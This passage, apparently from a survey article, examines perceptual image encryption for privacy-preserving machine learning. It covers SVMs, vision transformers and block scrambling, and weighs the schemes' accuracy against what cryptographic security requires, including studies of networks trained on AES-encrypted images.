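A support vector machine takes a little more explaining. It separates two classes, such as healthy scans and scans with a tumour, by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Each training image $x_i$ has a label $t_i$ of +1 or −1, and training gives it a weight $\alpha_i$. The machine then classifies a new image $x$ by the sign of

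$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i t_i\, x_i^\top x + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. The training images appear in this formula only through their inner products with the new image. The same is true of the optimisation problem that sets the weights, which uses only the inner products of training images with each other. Scrambled images therefore lead to the same weights and the same answers. Some support vector machines draw curved boundaries by replacing the inner product with another function, called a kernel. The usual kernels depend only on distances or inner products, so the argument covers them too.

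The negative-positive transformation also preserves distances, because $(255 - p) - (255 - q) = q - p$ and squaring removes the sign. But it changes inner products. If the key inverts the first pixel of both example images, 200 and 190 become 55 and 65, and the inner product drops from 51,800 to 17,375.

Normalising the data keeps inversion from changing the product of two images' values at the same pixel position. For each position, the provider subtracts the average over all training images from each value and divides by the standard deviation. If the first pixel has an average of 180 and a standard deviation of 20, the values 200 and 190 become 1 and 0.5. After inversion, the average is 75 and the standard deviation is still 20, so 55 and 65 become −1 and −0.5. The product is 0.5 in both cases. The provider can normalise the scrambled images without the key.

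### The face experiment

Kawamura and colleagues tested the idea on the Extended Yale Face Database B, which has 2,432 frontal photographs of 38 people. They split each person's 64 photographs evenly between training and testing. They scrambled the photographs in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, then multiplied each scrambled photograph by a random matrix to reduce it from 30,720 numbers to between 384 and 1,536. They trained one support vector machine per person to accept that person's photographs and reject everyone else's.

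With a common key, the support vector machines performed as well on scrambled faces as on plain ones. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did about as well on both. Each tree tests whether particular pixels are brighter than some threshold, and inverting a pixel turns the test "brighter than 90" into "darker than 165". The error rate, measured where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, was 10.4 per cent on plain images and 10.6 per cent on scrambled ones with 1,536 numbers per image. A small difference is expected because the random matrix preserves distances only approximately and random forests involve random choices during training.

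Normalisation has no drawback for the user here, since it also helps with plain images. With 768 numbers per image, it cut a support vector machine's error rate on plain faces from 36.9 to 2.5 per cent and its training time from 89 minutes to 23 seconds.

Kawamura and colleagues also gave each person a different key. The error rate of the support vector machine then fell from 2.2 per cent on plain images to 0.07 per cent on scrambled ones, with 1,536 numbers per image. With different keys, an impostor's photograph differs from the genuine ones in both face and key, which makes it much easier to reject, so the lower error rate does not mean that scrambling improves face recognition.

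The provider can run all these classifiers because it can calculate the distance between any two scrambled images without the key. It can therefore also find out which of the clinic's scans resemble each other, even if the clinic has not asked it to.

### Why convolutional networks suffer

Comparing images pixel by pixel works well for frontal portraits, where the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place. For ordinary photographs, people use neural networks, which for a long time were mostly convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. One filter might respond to vertical edges, and later layers combine the responses of neighbouring positions into larger shapes.

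If the client has shuffled the pixels, a 3 by 3 window contains nine values from unrelated places, and there are no edges to find. Training on shuffled images does not fully solve this, because a convolutional layer must use the same few weights everywhere and the pixels that belong together may be far apart. A layer that connects every input pixel to every unit could adapt to any fixed shuffle by learning the same weights in a different order.

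*MLP-Mixer* (2021) compared the two kinds of network. Mixer has no convolutional filters of this kind. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes each patch as a whole. The researchers trained Mixer and ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, on ordinary photographs and on photographs with shuffled patches. They also shuffled the pixels inside each patch, using the same shuffle for every patch. Mixer's results were identical on both sets, while ResNet's accuracy dropped significantly on the shuffled one. When they shuffled all the pixels across the whole image, Mixer's performance dropped by about 45 per cent and ResNet's by about 75 per cent.

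Encryption that leaves every pixel in place can still reduce a convolutional network's accuracy, because inverting some pixels but not their neighbours creates false edges throughout the image. In *Privacy-Preserving Clothing Classification using Vision Transformer for Thermal Comfort Estimation*, Chuman, Udagawa and Kiya (2026) found that such pixel-wise encryption lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 93.5 to 83.3 per cent. Block scrambling keeps the inside of each block intact but breaks up every shape larger than a block. Kiya and colleagues rate the accuracy of deep networks on encryption-then-compression (EtC) images as low. Tanaka's 2018 scheme addressed this problem by adding a layer before the convolutional network to adapt it to the scrambled blocks.

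### Why the scrambling cancels out in a vision transformer

A vision transformer already has a suitable first layer. It cuts the image into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, so each patch of a colour image is a row vector $x$ of $L = 16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ numbers. The patch embedding multiplies $x$ by a matrix $E$ with $L$ rows and $D$ columns and passes the $D$ numbers in $xE$ to the rest of the network. Each row of $E$ holds the weights for one position in $x$, and all patches share the same $E$.

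Suppose the client shuffles the numbers in every patch with the same permutation matrix $Q$, and the model's owner shuffles the rows of $E$ to match:

$$\hat{x} = xQ^\top, \qquad \hat{E} = QE$$

Multiplying the scrambled patch by the scrambled matrix gives

$$\hat{x}\hat{E} = xQ^\top QE = xE.$$

The rest of the network receives exactly the same numbers as it would from the plain image, so its answer is the same too.

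A patch of three numbers and an embedding with two columns are enough to check this:

$$(200,\ 120,\ 30)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (230,\ 270), \qquad (200,\ 30,\ 120)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = (230,\ 270)$$

If the client scrambles the patch but the owner does not change the matrix, the result is (320, 180), and the network receives the wrong input.

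Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, tested this cancellation with networks that locate objects in photographs. One network scored 51.4 out of 100 on plain images. When they scrambled only the images, the score fell to 0.04, and when they also scrambled the matrix $E$, it recovered to 50.1. (They give the size of $E$ as $D$ by $L$, but their equations work only with $L$ by $D$.) In theory the score should have recovered completely. Sueyoshi and colleagues attribute the gap to JPEG compression in the photo collection. But the cancellation works for any pixel values, so compression could explain the gap only if some lossy step came after the scrambling, such as saving the scrambled images as JPEG files. Such a step would be damaging, because shuffling pixels inside the patches destroys the smoothness that JPEG relies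 on.

The negative-positive transformation also cancels. In *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022) first rescale the pixels from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], so inverting a pixel only changes its sign. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.6 after rescaling, and its inverse, 0.2, becomes −0.6. The owner compensates by changing the signs in the matching row of $E$.

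Kiya, Iijima and colleagues treat block scrambling differently because it changes the order of the patches but not their contents. A transformer compares every patch with every other patch, wherever they are, and its only information about their positions comes from the position embedding, a separate vector added for each place in the sequence. If the owner reorders these vectors in the same way as the patches, each patch still gets the vector for its original place. The network classifies the image from an extra entry in the sequence, which the scrambling does not move.

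In this arrangement, a trusted developer trains the model on plain images, scrambles the model's embeddings and uploads the model to the provider. The developer gives clients the key. Changing the key requires scrambling the embeddings again, but not retraining the model.

The client can also have the model trained on scrambled images from the start. *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer* (2022) explains that the shuffle is a reversible linear operation and the patch embedding is a learned linear operation. For every matrix $E$ that works on plain images, $QE$ works equally well on scrambled ones. The two should be equally easy to learn from random weights, which agrees with Mixer's identical results.

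The method works with any invertible matrix, not only a permutation. *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (2023) uses a matrix of random numbers. If the client multiplies each patch by $A^{-1}$ and the owner replaces $E$ with $AE$, $A^{-1}$ and $A$ again cancel. The method also works outside transformers. *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (2022) uses it for pixel shuffling and inversion in ConvMixer, a convolutional network that begins with a patch embedding. The cancellation takes place entirely in that first layer.

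### Why the same cannot work for AES

No matrix in the first layer can undo AES, because the table that AES uses to replace bytes is not linear and, in a secure mode, the relation between pixels and ciphertext changes with every image. A more general argument shows that if AES is secure, no network, however large, can find another way to learn from the ciphertext.

Suppose a network trained on AES-encrypted chest scans reports a tumour for 60 per cent of the scans that show one and 40 per cent of the healthy ones. It would be a poor diagnostic tool, but an attacker could use it to do better than chance in the indistinguishability game. The attacker submits a random healthy scan and a random scan with a tumour, runs the network on the ciphertext that comes back, and guesses the scan with the tumour if the network reports one and the healthy one otherwise.

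Let $a$ be the probability that the network says "tumour" when there is one, and $b$ the probability that it says so when there isn't. The attacker's chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b).$$

Suppose a network labels a fraction $a$ of encrypted diseased scans and a fraction $b$ of encrypted healthy scans as "tumour". If $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.4$ and both kinds of scan are equally likely, someone using the network to guess which kind was encrypted is right 60 per cent of the time. With a secure cipher, this chance must stay close to half, so $a$ and $b$ must be practically equal, and the network's labels carry practically no information about which scans are diseased.

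Training does not get around this. The attacker in the game may request other encryptions under the same key, so it can train on millions of labelled ciphertexts before the challenge. The argument therefore applies to a provider with as many labelled examples as it can collect, unless it also has infeasible computing power.

So a network that learned from properly encrypted scans would be a new attack on AES. The argument also depends on how the clinic uses the cipher.

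First, the clinic must use a secure mode and a fresh starting value for every image. *Distinguishing Tor From Other Encrypted Network Traffic Through Character Analysis* (2024) notes that TLS 1.2, a version of the protocol that protects web connections, widely uses cipher block chaining, and that another mode common across the internet is based on counter mode. Cipher block chaining and counter mode are both secure if the starting values are chosen properly.

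Second, the encrypted messages must have the same length. If the clinic compresses its scans before encrypting them, the file sizes will vary with the content, and a network could learn something from the sizes alone. The clinic can prevent this by padding all files to one length.

The argument applies only to answers that the provider can read. It does not rule out homomorphic encryption, which lets a provider classify an encrypted scan, because the answer is also encrypted and the provider learns nothing from it.

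Perceptual encryption under a common key falls outside the argument because it fails the indistinguishability test to begin with.

### Networks trained on AES-encrypted images

Several researchers have nevertheless trained networks on AES-encrypted images and reported accuracies well above chance. Where the mode is known, they used AES in a way that always encrypts the same image to the same ciphertext.

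Classifiers do best on images encrypted in electronic codebook mode, because a network can learn which ciphertext blocks stand for blank groups of pixels. *Investigating Protection of Deep Learning Visual Features on ECB Encrypted Images* (2021) used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, on which random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. Networks trained on the encrypted digits reached about 80 per cent accuracy, but fell below 10 per cent on digits encrypted under another key and on the original digits. *Application of Deep Learning in Classification of Encrypted Images* (Shrotriya, Saxena and Mishra, 2021) reported 100 per cent accuracy on the researchers' own images with AES-128 and three other ciphers in this mode. The study followed a 2020 finding by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that the video service Zoom was using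 AES-128 in electronic codebook mode.

Less structure survives in cipher block chaining. Balinsky, Krzemiński and Balinsky (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, encrypted MNIST in this mode but used the same key and starting value for every image. Their network classified 36.9 per cent of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.1 per cent on plain images. When they gave every image its own key, accuracy fell to 9.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

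The classifier probably relies on the beginning of each ciphertext. With a fixed key and starting value, two images have identical ciphertexts up to the first group of pixels in which they differ. Most images of handwritten digits begin with several black rows, so the place where a ciphertext departs from the usual beginning shows roughly where the first stroke starts. The accuracy above 10 per cent measures what the encryption leaks, although Balinsky and colleagues present fixed-key encryption as a way to learn from private data.

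Counter mode with a fixed starting value is weaker still, because it combines the same key byte with the same position in every image. Hauptmann and Adler (2020), in *On the unreasonable effectiveness of CNNs*, trained a network on 90,000 small colour photographs and their encrypted versions. It then produced blurry but recognisable versions of 10,000 unseen photographs. These averaged 0.62 on structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Using the average of all training photographs as every answer scored 0.16. A network trained in the same way on images encrypted with cipher block chaining learned nothing useful. Hauptmann and Adler stress that reusing the key and starting value is unsafe and that their result does not show that networks can crack encryption.

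Other reports are harder to interpret. In *Measure the Psychometric Functions of Deep Learning Models in Encrypted Image Recognition*, Yao and Xu encrypted brain scans with AES and three older ciphers, then trained three convolutional networks to sort them into three types of tumour and "no tumour". Accuracy was around 40 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent on plain scans. Always answering "no tumour" would have been right for 31 per cent of the test images. Yao and Xu do not say which mode of operation they used. They encrypted JPEG files, whose length depends on the content, and then brought the encrypted data to a common length. If that step left the original length visible, the networks could have used it, however strong the encryption. This would also explain why accuracy hardly changed with the cipher or key length.

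Yao and Xu also cite two earlier experiments with AES, again without naming the mode. Wang and colleagues reached 79.8 per cent accuracy in 2017, and Alzamily and colleagues reached 99.75 per cent in 2022. These figures are far more likely to come from a repeated starting value, a clue in the file length or a mistake in the test than from an unnoticed break of AES.

In *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning*, Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026) used short messages instead of images. They trained networks to distinguish encryptions of 16 zero bytes from encryptions of 16 random bytes, so guessing would be right half the time. They first made a typical programming mistake on purpose and reset the counter or starting value after every 1,000 messages. The zero message then had only 1,000 possible ciphertexts, and the best network was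 right 99.9 per cent of the time. With a reset after every 10,000 messages, accuracy ranged from 54 per cent for the smallest network to 98 per cent for the best. A standard statistical test for randomness did not detect the repetition in either case, because they applied it to each ciphertext separately and the repetition shows only when many ciphertexts are compared.

Without such mistakes, the networks failed. Calderon and colleagues tested 18 combinations of two ciphers, each including at least one secure cipher, and accuracy was always within 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent. They did not test properly used AES on its own. The networks recognised every message encrypted with RSA without padding, which is deterministic, but did no better than chance when random padding was added.

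These networks can detect very small weaknesses. With ten times as much training data, they were right 50.16 per cent of the time on RC4, an old cipher with a known slight bias. Over millions of test messages, that is far too much above 50 per cent to be luck. But Calderon and colleagues warn that a network's failure proves nothing about security. In one test, the networks had to say whether a message encrypted with unpadded RSA matched a second message in plain text. They did no better than chance, although anyone with the public key could have found the answer by encrypting the second message and comparing the results.

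## The case for perceptual encryption

Kiya and colleagues, who support perceptual encryption, call full encryption with ciphers such as RSA and AES the most secure option for images and video. Ahmad and Shin (2022) agree in *A Pixel-based Encryption Method for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning Models*, but look for a weaker method that lets an outside company analyse medical scans or surveillance footage without decrypting them.

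### A trade-off between security and use

Kiya and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and other requirements, and perceptual encryption gives up some security to meet those requirements. A photo service may need a file that still opens as a valid JPEG, a small device may lack the computing power for heavy cryptography, and a cloud company has to run its neural network on the images its clients send.

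Tanaka (2018), in *Learnable Image Encryption*, introduced perceptual encryption to deep learning with surveillance cameras in mind. The company that holds the footage is often not the one that trains the network. If the trainer decrypts the footage, its developers can watch what everyone in it is doing, and so can the operator once the system is running. Tanaka therefore wanted to encrypt images "only for human not for machine".

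In this view, the harm to prevent is somebody recognising a person, time or place in the picture. Sirichotedumrong, Maekawa and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks with Pixel-Based Image Encryption Considering Data Augmentation*, do not try to hide an image's class, since the network has to find it. This suits a shop that counts its customers and does not need their faces. It suits the clinic less well, because a chest scan shows no face and its most sensitive information is the diagnosis.

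Madono, Tanaka and colleagues (2020), in *Block-wise Scrambled Image Recognition Using Adaptation Network*, rate plain images as "easy" to attack, scrambled images as "medium" and homomorphically encrypted images as "difficult". They also write that scrambled images are "not exactly encrypted". Medium protection helps against a curious employee who opens a folder and finds only coloured noise. But Kiya and colleagues also count the provider as an adversary, and a provider can put far more effort into an attack than a curious employee.

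Perceptual encryption also adds no computation for the provider, which runs an ordinary network on an ordinary image of the same size. Homomorphic encryption protects much more, but Sirichotedumrong and colleagues objected in 2019 that CryptoNets, a well-known early system, could use only polynomial functions inside the network, which ruled out the best models of the time.

Scrambling also takes the client little time, though more relative to training and classification than *Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer* (Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2025) suggests. The paper reports 0.034 seconds to scramble one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and calls this negligible next to 293 seconds for one pass of training and 37 seconds for classification. Those two times almost certainly cover all 50,000 training images and all 10,000 test images, so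 scrambling took about six times as long per image as a pass of training and nine times as long as classification. A thirtieth of a second still hardly matters to a clinic sending one scan, and faster code could probably shorten it.

### Learnable schemes from 2018 to 2022

Researchers tested most of the early schemes on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of subjects such as frogs, cats and cars. With ten classes, random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time.

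Tanaka's scheme cuts the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and splits each 8-bit colour value into an upper and a lower half of 4 bits. A value of 200, for example, is 12 × 16 + 8, so its halves are 12 and 8. A block has 48 colour values and therefore 96 halves. The scheme inverts some of the halves, chosen by the key, so that 12 becomes 15 − 12 = 3. It then shuffles all 96 in an order set by the key and rejoins them in pairs to form the pixels of the scrambled block. It treats every block the same way, with the same key.

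Tanaka also tried shuffling whole pixels inside each block without splitting or inverting them, and the outlines of objects remained visible. Shuffling alone does not change a block's average brightness, so a coarse mosaic of the picture remains.

Tanaka put an adaptation layer in front of the network. It applies a 4-by-4-pixel filter and moves it four pixels at a time, so each step covers exactly one block. One set of weights is enough because all blocks are scrambled the same way. A few more layers restore the original resolution, and any ordinary network can follow. Accuracy was 86.3 per cent on scrambled images, 88.4 per cent on plain ones and 46.8 per cent on images encrypted with a conventional chaotic cipher.

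The layer mattered less than the classifier that followed it. Madono and colleagues trained a stronger classifier on images scrambled with Tanaka's scheme, and it reached 94.9 per cent accuracy without the layer and 94.5 per cent with it.

Pixel-wise encryption, which inverts colour values and reorders the colours separately for each pixel, came a year later. Sirichotedumrong and colleagues designed it so that training images could be augmented after encryption. Augmentation adds altered copies of the images, for instance mirrored or shifted by a few pixels. If the server can make these copies, the client has much less to upload.

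Shifting an image scrambled with Tanaka's scheme moves the block borders, so the filters of the adaptation layer cover parts of several blocks. Accuracy was 85.8 per cent when the client made the shifted copies before encryption and 56.4 per cent when the server made them afterwards. Pixel-wise encryption has no blocks to misalign, and the same change lowered accuracy only from 90.7 to 87.0 per cent. Accuracy on plain images was 93.0 per cent.

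A second pixel-wise scheme from 2019 gives every image its own key. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya, in *A GAN-Based Image Transformation Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, found almost no difference in accuracy between a common key (91.3 per cent) and per-image keys (91.1 per cent). This is probably because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, while the key encrypts each pixel differently. Even with a common key, the network has to process pixels encrypted in every possible way within a single image, so changing the key between images adds little difficulty.

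For more security than Tanaka's scheme offers, Madono and colleagues gave each block its own key and shuffled the blocks. An ordinary network reached only 67.1 per cent accuracy on the encrypted images, so they built a larger adaptation network. It has a separate small network for each of the 64 blocks, followed by a matrix that learns roughly how to put the blocks back in order. They also trained it to produce smooth output, because neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other. Accuracy rose to 83.1 per cent, still well below the 96.7 per cent for plain images.

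Other researchers dropped the key and trained a network to disguise the images. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya first added strong noise to training images, calculated so that an existing classifier would still recognise them. They then trained a second network to turn any plain image into a similarly disguised one. The training rewarded outputs that looked different from the original but were still easy to classify. Kiya and colleagues also describe a method based on U-Net, a network that turns one image into another. Its disguised images can be classified as accurately as plain ones, but the method works only for classifying new images, not for training a model on disguised ones.

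Ahmad and Shin returned to pixel-wise encryption because earlier versions had failed against chosen-plaintext attacks. Their method combines each selected value with a different number from a chaotic formula, the logistic map, instead of inverting it. About half of the colour values skip this step, which probably helps explain why the network still does well.

| Scheme | Keys | Plain images (%) | Scrambled images (%) | Tested by |
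|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka's scheme with adaptation layer | common | 88.4 | 86.3 | Tanaka |
| Tanaka's scheme, stronger classifier | common | 96.7 | 94.9 | Madono and colleagues |
| Pixel-wise | per image | 95.1 | 91.1 | Sirichotedumrong and Kiya |
| Tanaka's scheme plus block scrambling | different for each block | 96.7 | 83.1 | Madono and colleagues |
| Disguising network | none | 95.1 | 90.7 | Sirichotedumrong and Kiya |
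| Pixel-wise with chaotic sequence | common | 96.7 | 94.6 | Ahmad and Shin |

The studies use different networks, so only the gap between the two accuracy columns can be compared across them. The gap also depends on how easy the task is. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of tiny photographs but 100 classes, the gap grew from 4 to 10 points for pixel-wise encryption with per-image keys, from 14 to 21 for Madono and colleagues' scheme, and from 2 to 5 for Ahmad and Shin's.

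### Results with vision transformers

Most of these losses disappear with a vision transformer if the model's owner scrambles its first layer with the client's key, because the two scramblings cancel out. The clearest example is an experiment by Chuman and colleagues on clothing. Some heating and cooling systems use cameras to estimate how warmly people are dressed, and the researchers wanted to send the pictures to a cloud service without showing the people in them. They trained a vision transformer on plain photographs to recognise four types of clothing and then scrambled the model. Its accuracy was 95.65 per cent on both plain and scrambled images, and the figures for each type of clothing were also identical. With pixel-wise encryption and a convolutional network, accuracy on long-sleeved shirts had dropped from 91 to 67 per cent.

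*Learnable Cube Based Video Encryption for Privacy Preserving Action Recognition* (Ishikawa, 2024) applied perceptual encryption to video by scrambling small cubes that extend over several frames. The matching vision transformer did not need retraining on scrambled video.

Object detection is a harder test than classification because the network must also locate each object. Sueyoshi and colleagues measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a network finds more of the objects and outlines them more accurately. On COCO, a standard collection with 80 kinds of object, the smallest of their three networks scored 50.1 on scrambled images and 51.4 on plain ones. They repeated the comparison with larger networks, a second detection method and a set of labels covering 1,203 kinds of object. Across all twelve comparisons, scrambling lowered the score by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

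Sueyoshi and colleagues report no attack tests. Their encryption shuffles the values inside each block of 16 by 16 pixels but leaves the blocks in place, so each block keeps its average brightness. The rough layout of the scene therefore remains in the scrambled image.

A model trained on unscrambled images scores near zero on scrambled ones, and supporters point out that a similar mismatch makes a stolen model of little use to someone without the key. Kiya and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained on images in which selected values in each block were inverted using a key. Its accuracy was 93.4 per cent with the correct key and averaged 12.5 per cent across 100 wrong keys.

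In all these vision transformer experiments, a trusted developer trains on plain images. A client may instead want the provider to train a model on scrambled images, usually starting from one pretrained on ordinary photographs. Nagamori, Shiota and Kiya (2023), in *Domain Adaptation for Efficiently Fine-tuning Vision Transformer with Encrypted Images*, reduced the loss of accuracy by adapting the pretrained model to the encryption before training it on the scrambled images.

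Lin, Imaizumi and Kiya (2025), in *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation*, wanted to do such training cheaply. Low-rank adaptation leaves the existing weights of a model fixed and trains only small additional matrices. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, shuffled the values in each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one common key, and compared three ways of training:

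| Method | Trained weights (millions) | Plain images (%) | Scrambled images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.56 | 98.16 | 96.16 |
| MeLo, an existing low-rank method | 0.15 | 98.36 | 90.05 |
| Low-rank method plus patch embedding | 0.71 | 97.98 | 96.35 |

MeLo does well on plain images but loses eight points on scrambled ones because it leaves the patch embedding fixed. That layer was trained on pixels in their normal order, so on scrambled images its outputs differ from those the rest of the network was trained on, and MeLo's small additional matrices can only partly correct for this. When Lin and colleagues also trained the patch embedding, the model did as well as after full training, though they changed less than one per cent of the weights.

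### A new key for every image

All these vision transformer schemes need a common key. If one client loses it, everyone's images are at risk, and a model trained on scrambled images has to be retrained whenever the key changes. Hirose and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer on images that each had their own key. The model cannot learn to reverse one fixed shuffle, so it has to rely on properties that all shuffles preserve, such as the average colour of an area.

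In this scheme, the client first rearranges the image's blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, then shuffles the pixels of each colour inside every block, or inside four smaller squares of 8 by 8, and finally reorders the colour channels. The keys for shuffling pixels and colours are new for each image, but all clients and the model's developer share one key for rearranging the blocks, and the developer reorders the model's position embedding to match. The scheme therefore still involves a shared key, despite the paper's title, although a thief who gets it cannot undo the shuffling inside the blocks.

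Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 90 per cent, whereas a model trained with a common key failed badly on images with new keys. But CIFAR-10 is an unusually easy test for this method because its photographs are enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels wide. Each original pixel becomes a 7 by 7 square, blended slightly with its neighbours, so an 8 by 8 block of the enlarged image contains little more than one original pixel, and shuffling the pixels within the block hardly changes it. With sharper photographs from Tiny ImageNet, which are 64 pixels wide, Hirose and colleagues saw a larger drop in accuracy, which they attributed to lost detail. The clinic's scan has detail down to the single pixel, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on it.

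Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management*, tested semantic segmentation, where detail matters more because the network has to label every pixel, for example as road, car or person. They used street photographs of 768 by 768 pixels from Cityscapes, a dataset made for research on self-driving cars, and left the blocks in place, so this version needs no shared key.

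| Images | Pixels labelled correctly (%) | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.9 | 61.6 |
| Shuffled within 4 by 4 pixels | 91.7 | 56.1 |
| Shuffled within 8 by 8 pixels | 90.3 | 50.0 |
| Shuffled within 16 by 16 pixels | 88.4 | 44.5 |

The overlap compares the area that the network assigns to each class with the true area of that class, then averages over all classes, so poles count as much as road. The share of correctly labelled pixels falls much less because large surfaces such as road and buildings make up most of a street scene. The overlap is therefore the better measure for a system that has to notice pedestrians.

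The smallest squares give the best accuracy but hide the least. The researchers note that even these squares make car number plates unreadable. But the street remains visible as a mosaic of 192 by 192 tiles. This may be enough to recognise the place, which is one of the things supporters of perceptual encryption want to protect.

Per-image keys are also useful when several organisations train a model together. In *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (Aso, Shiota and Kiya, 2024), each participant encrypts its own training images and then throws away the keys. *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation* (Itabashi, Sawada and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to federated learning, in which each participant trains the model on its own computers and sends the server only the changes to the weights. Because researchers have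 reconstructed training images from such changes, Itabashi and colleagues scrambled the images before training and also replaced some of the changes with zeros.

Zeros alone barely reduced accuracy, but scrambling lowered it a lot. With five participants and CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 98.4 per cent on plain images, 88.8 per cent with half of the blocks scrambled and 51.4 per cent with all of them scrambled. This is far below the result of the 2025 scheme, probably because here even the order of the blocks changes from image to image, so no position embedding can match it. The training was also short, at ten passes over the data. Itabashi and colleagues recommend scrambling all blocks when privacy comes first, but they do not promise complete protection.

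### What classification scores leave out

Most of the evidence for learnable encryption comes from classification, and a network can often classify an image without using much of its structure. For example, a patch of striped fur may be enough to recognise a tiger, wherever the patch appears. In *Beyond Classification*, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that depend more on how the parts of an image are arranged. They tested schemes they had no part in designing, including Tanaka's scheme, its extension by Madono and colleagues, and a version of the block scrambling used for encryption-then-compression.

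Networks were trained from scratch on scrambled images, with one fixed key for training and testing. They had no adaptation layers and no information about the key.

In the classification task, a convolutional network sorted animal photographs into 15 species. It reached 87.0 per cent accuracy on plain images, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. It stayed well above guessing with every method and block size, as the supporters' results would suggest. But that is a low bar, because the network also reached 57.1 per cent on photographs so blurred that hardly any detail was left, and 27.8 per cent on images whose pixels had all been shuffled at random.

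For the second task, Ranke and colleagues rotated a photograph by two random angles, scrambled both versions and had a network estimate the difference between the angles. On plain images its average error was 2.5 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. Inverting values, reordering colours and turning blocks did little harm. Moving small blocks did much more, because it destroyed the cues that show which way is up. Moving large blocks did less harm because it left enough of the layout intact. The network did badly on images scrambled with the extended Tanaka scheme at every block size, because the scheme changes both the contents of the blocks and their order.

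For the third, Ranke and colleagues cut each photograph into 16, 36 or 64 pieces and trained a network to put the pieces back in place. When they shuffled the pixels of each block afresh, with no fixed key, the network did little better than guessing once the blocks were as large as the pieces. With a fixed key, it solved many of the scrambled puzzles, but its score fell towards chance when they tested it with a different key. The network had apparently learned patterns that the key produces. It might have learned, for example, where the shuffle puts the pixels from the edge of a block, which helps it match neighbouring pieces, but only under that key.

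A high puzzle score under a fixed key is therefore both a success and a warning, because an attacker also wants to reassemble the picture. Ranke and colleagues interpret such scores as a possible sign of leakage.

Ranke and colleagues' results are compatible with the detection scores of Sueyoshi and colleagues. A model trained on plain images has learned about edges, shapes and positions. That knowledge still applies after the model's owner scrambles its first layer to match the client's key, whether the task is classification, locating objects or estimating angles. Ranke and colleagues' networks, however, had to learn about edges and positions from images in which the encryption had displaced them. For classification and angles, they also used convolutional networks, which cope much worse with displaced pixels than vision transformers do.

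However, the damage can be avoided only if the scrambling is the same for every image, its blocks are the same size as the model's patches, and someone who knows the key adapts the model. Per-image keys leave no single scrambling to adapt to, and the fall in overlap on street scenes from 61.6 to 44.5 is the kind of damage one would expect from Ranke and colleagues' tests. Ranke and colleagues have not yet shown that these quick tests predict performance on full tasks such as detection, which they name as the next step.

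Fitting a model to the encryption also puts key-related information on the provider's computers. Madono and colleagues acknowledge that a third party could analyse their adaptation network to learn how the scrambling works.

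## The case against perceptual encryption

Critics of perceptual encryption argue that the accuracy figures that show its usefulness also show that it is insecure. Lin and colleagues' model labelled 96 per cent of scrambled photographs correctly, which means that someone without the key can find out what is in a scrambled photograph. By the earlier argument about AES, a cipher whose output a network can learn from is not secure in the cryptographer's sense.

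Revealing the label alone may do no harm, because the provider is supposed to produce it, but the encrypted image may also reveal other information about the picture. A CIFAR-10 label has ten possible values and so carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while the photograph takes up 24,576 bits. An accuracy test shows that the label information survives encryption, but it doesn't measure how much of the rest does. None of the learnable schemes described so far has a proved upper limit on that amount. Kang and Liu could calculate one for their cipher, but only for pixels that are independent of each other.

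### The argument from definitions

Tanaka's scheme always encrypts the same image the same way. Chang and Case (2020), in *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, point out that no such scheme can be secure against an attacker who can submit images for encryption. The attacker never needs the key, so a longer key or a more elaborate shuffle does not help.

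Within a single image, two equal blocks also come out equal, as in electronic codebook mode.

The designers do not really dispute this. Tanaka, as quoted by Chang and Case, concedes that scrambled images are "not exactly encrypted", "although the perceptual information can be hidden". Ranke and colleagues call a transformation encryption if the key can reverse it, and add that "security is not part of this definition". This use of the word is consistent, but a clinic that buys "image encryption" will probably assume that the term includes security.

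Supporters can object that the indistinguishability test is too strict for a method meant to reveal the label. A fair test would have to allow for that disclosure.

### What the theory of instance encoding rules out

Carlini, Deng and colleagues devised such a test in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). An instance encoding transforms training images so that an ordinary learning algorithm can train on the result. The transformation can be arbitrarily complex and can use randomness, so the definition covers adding noise and blending images as well as scrambling pixels.

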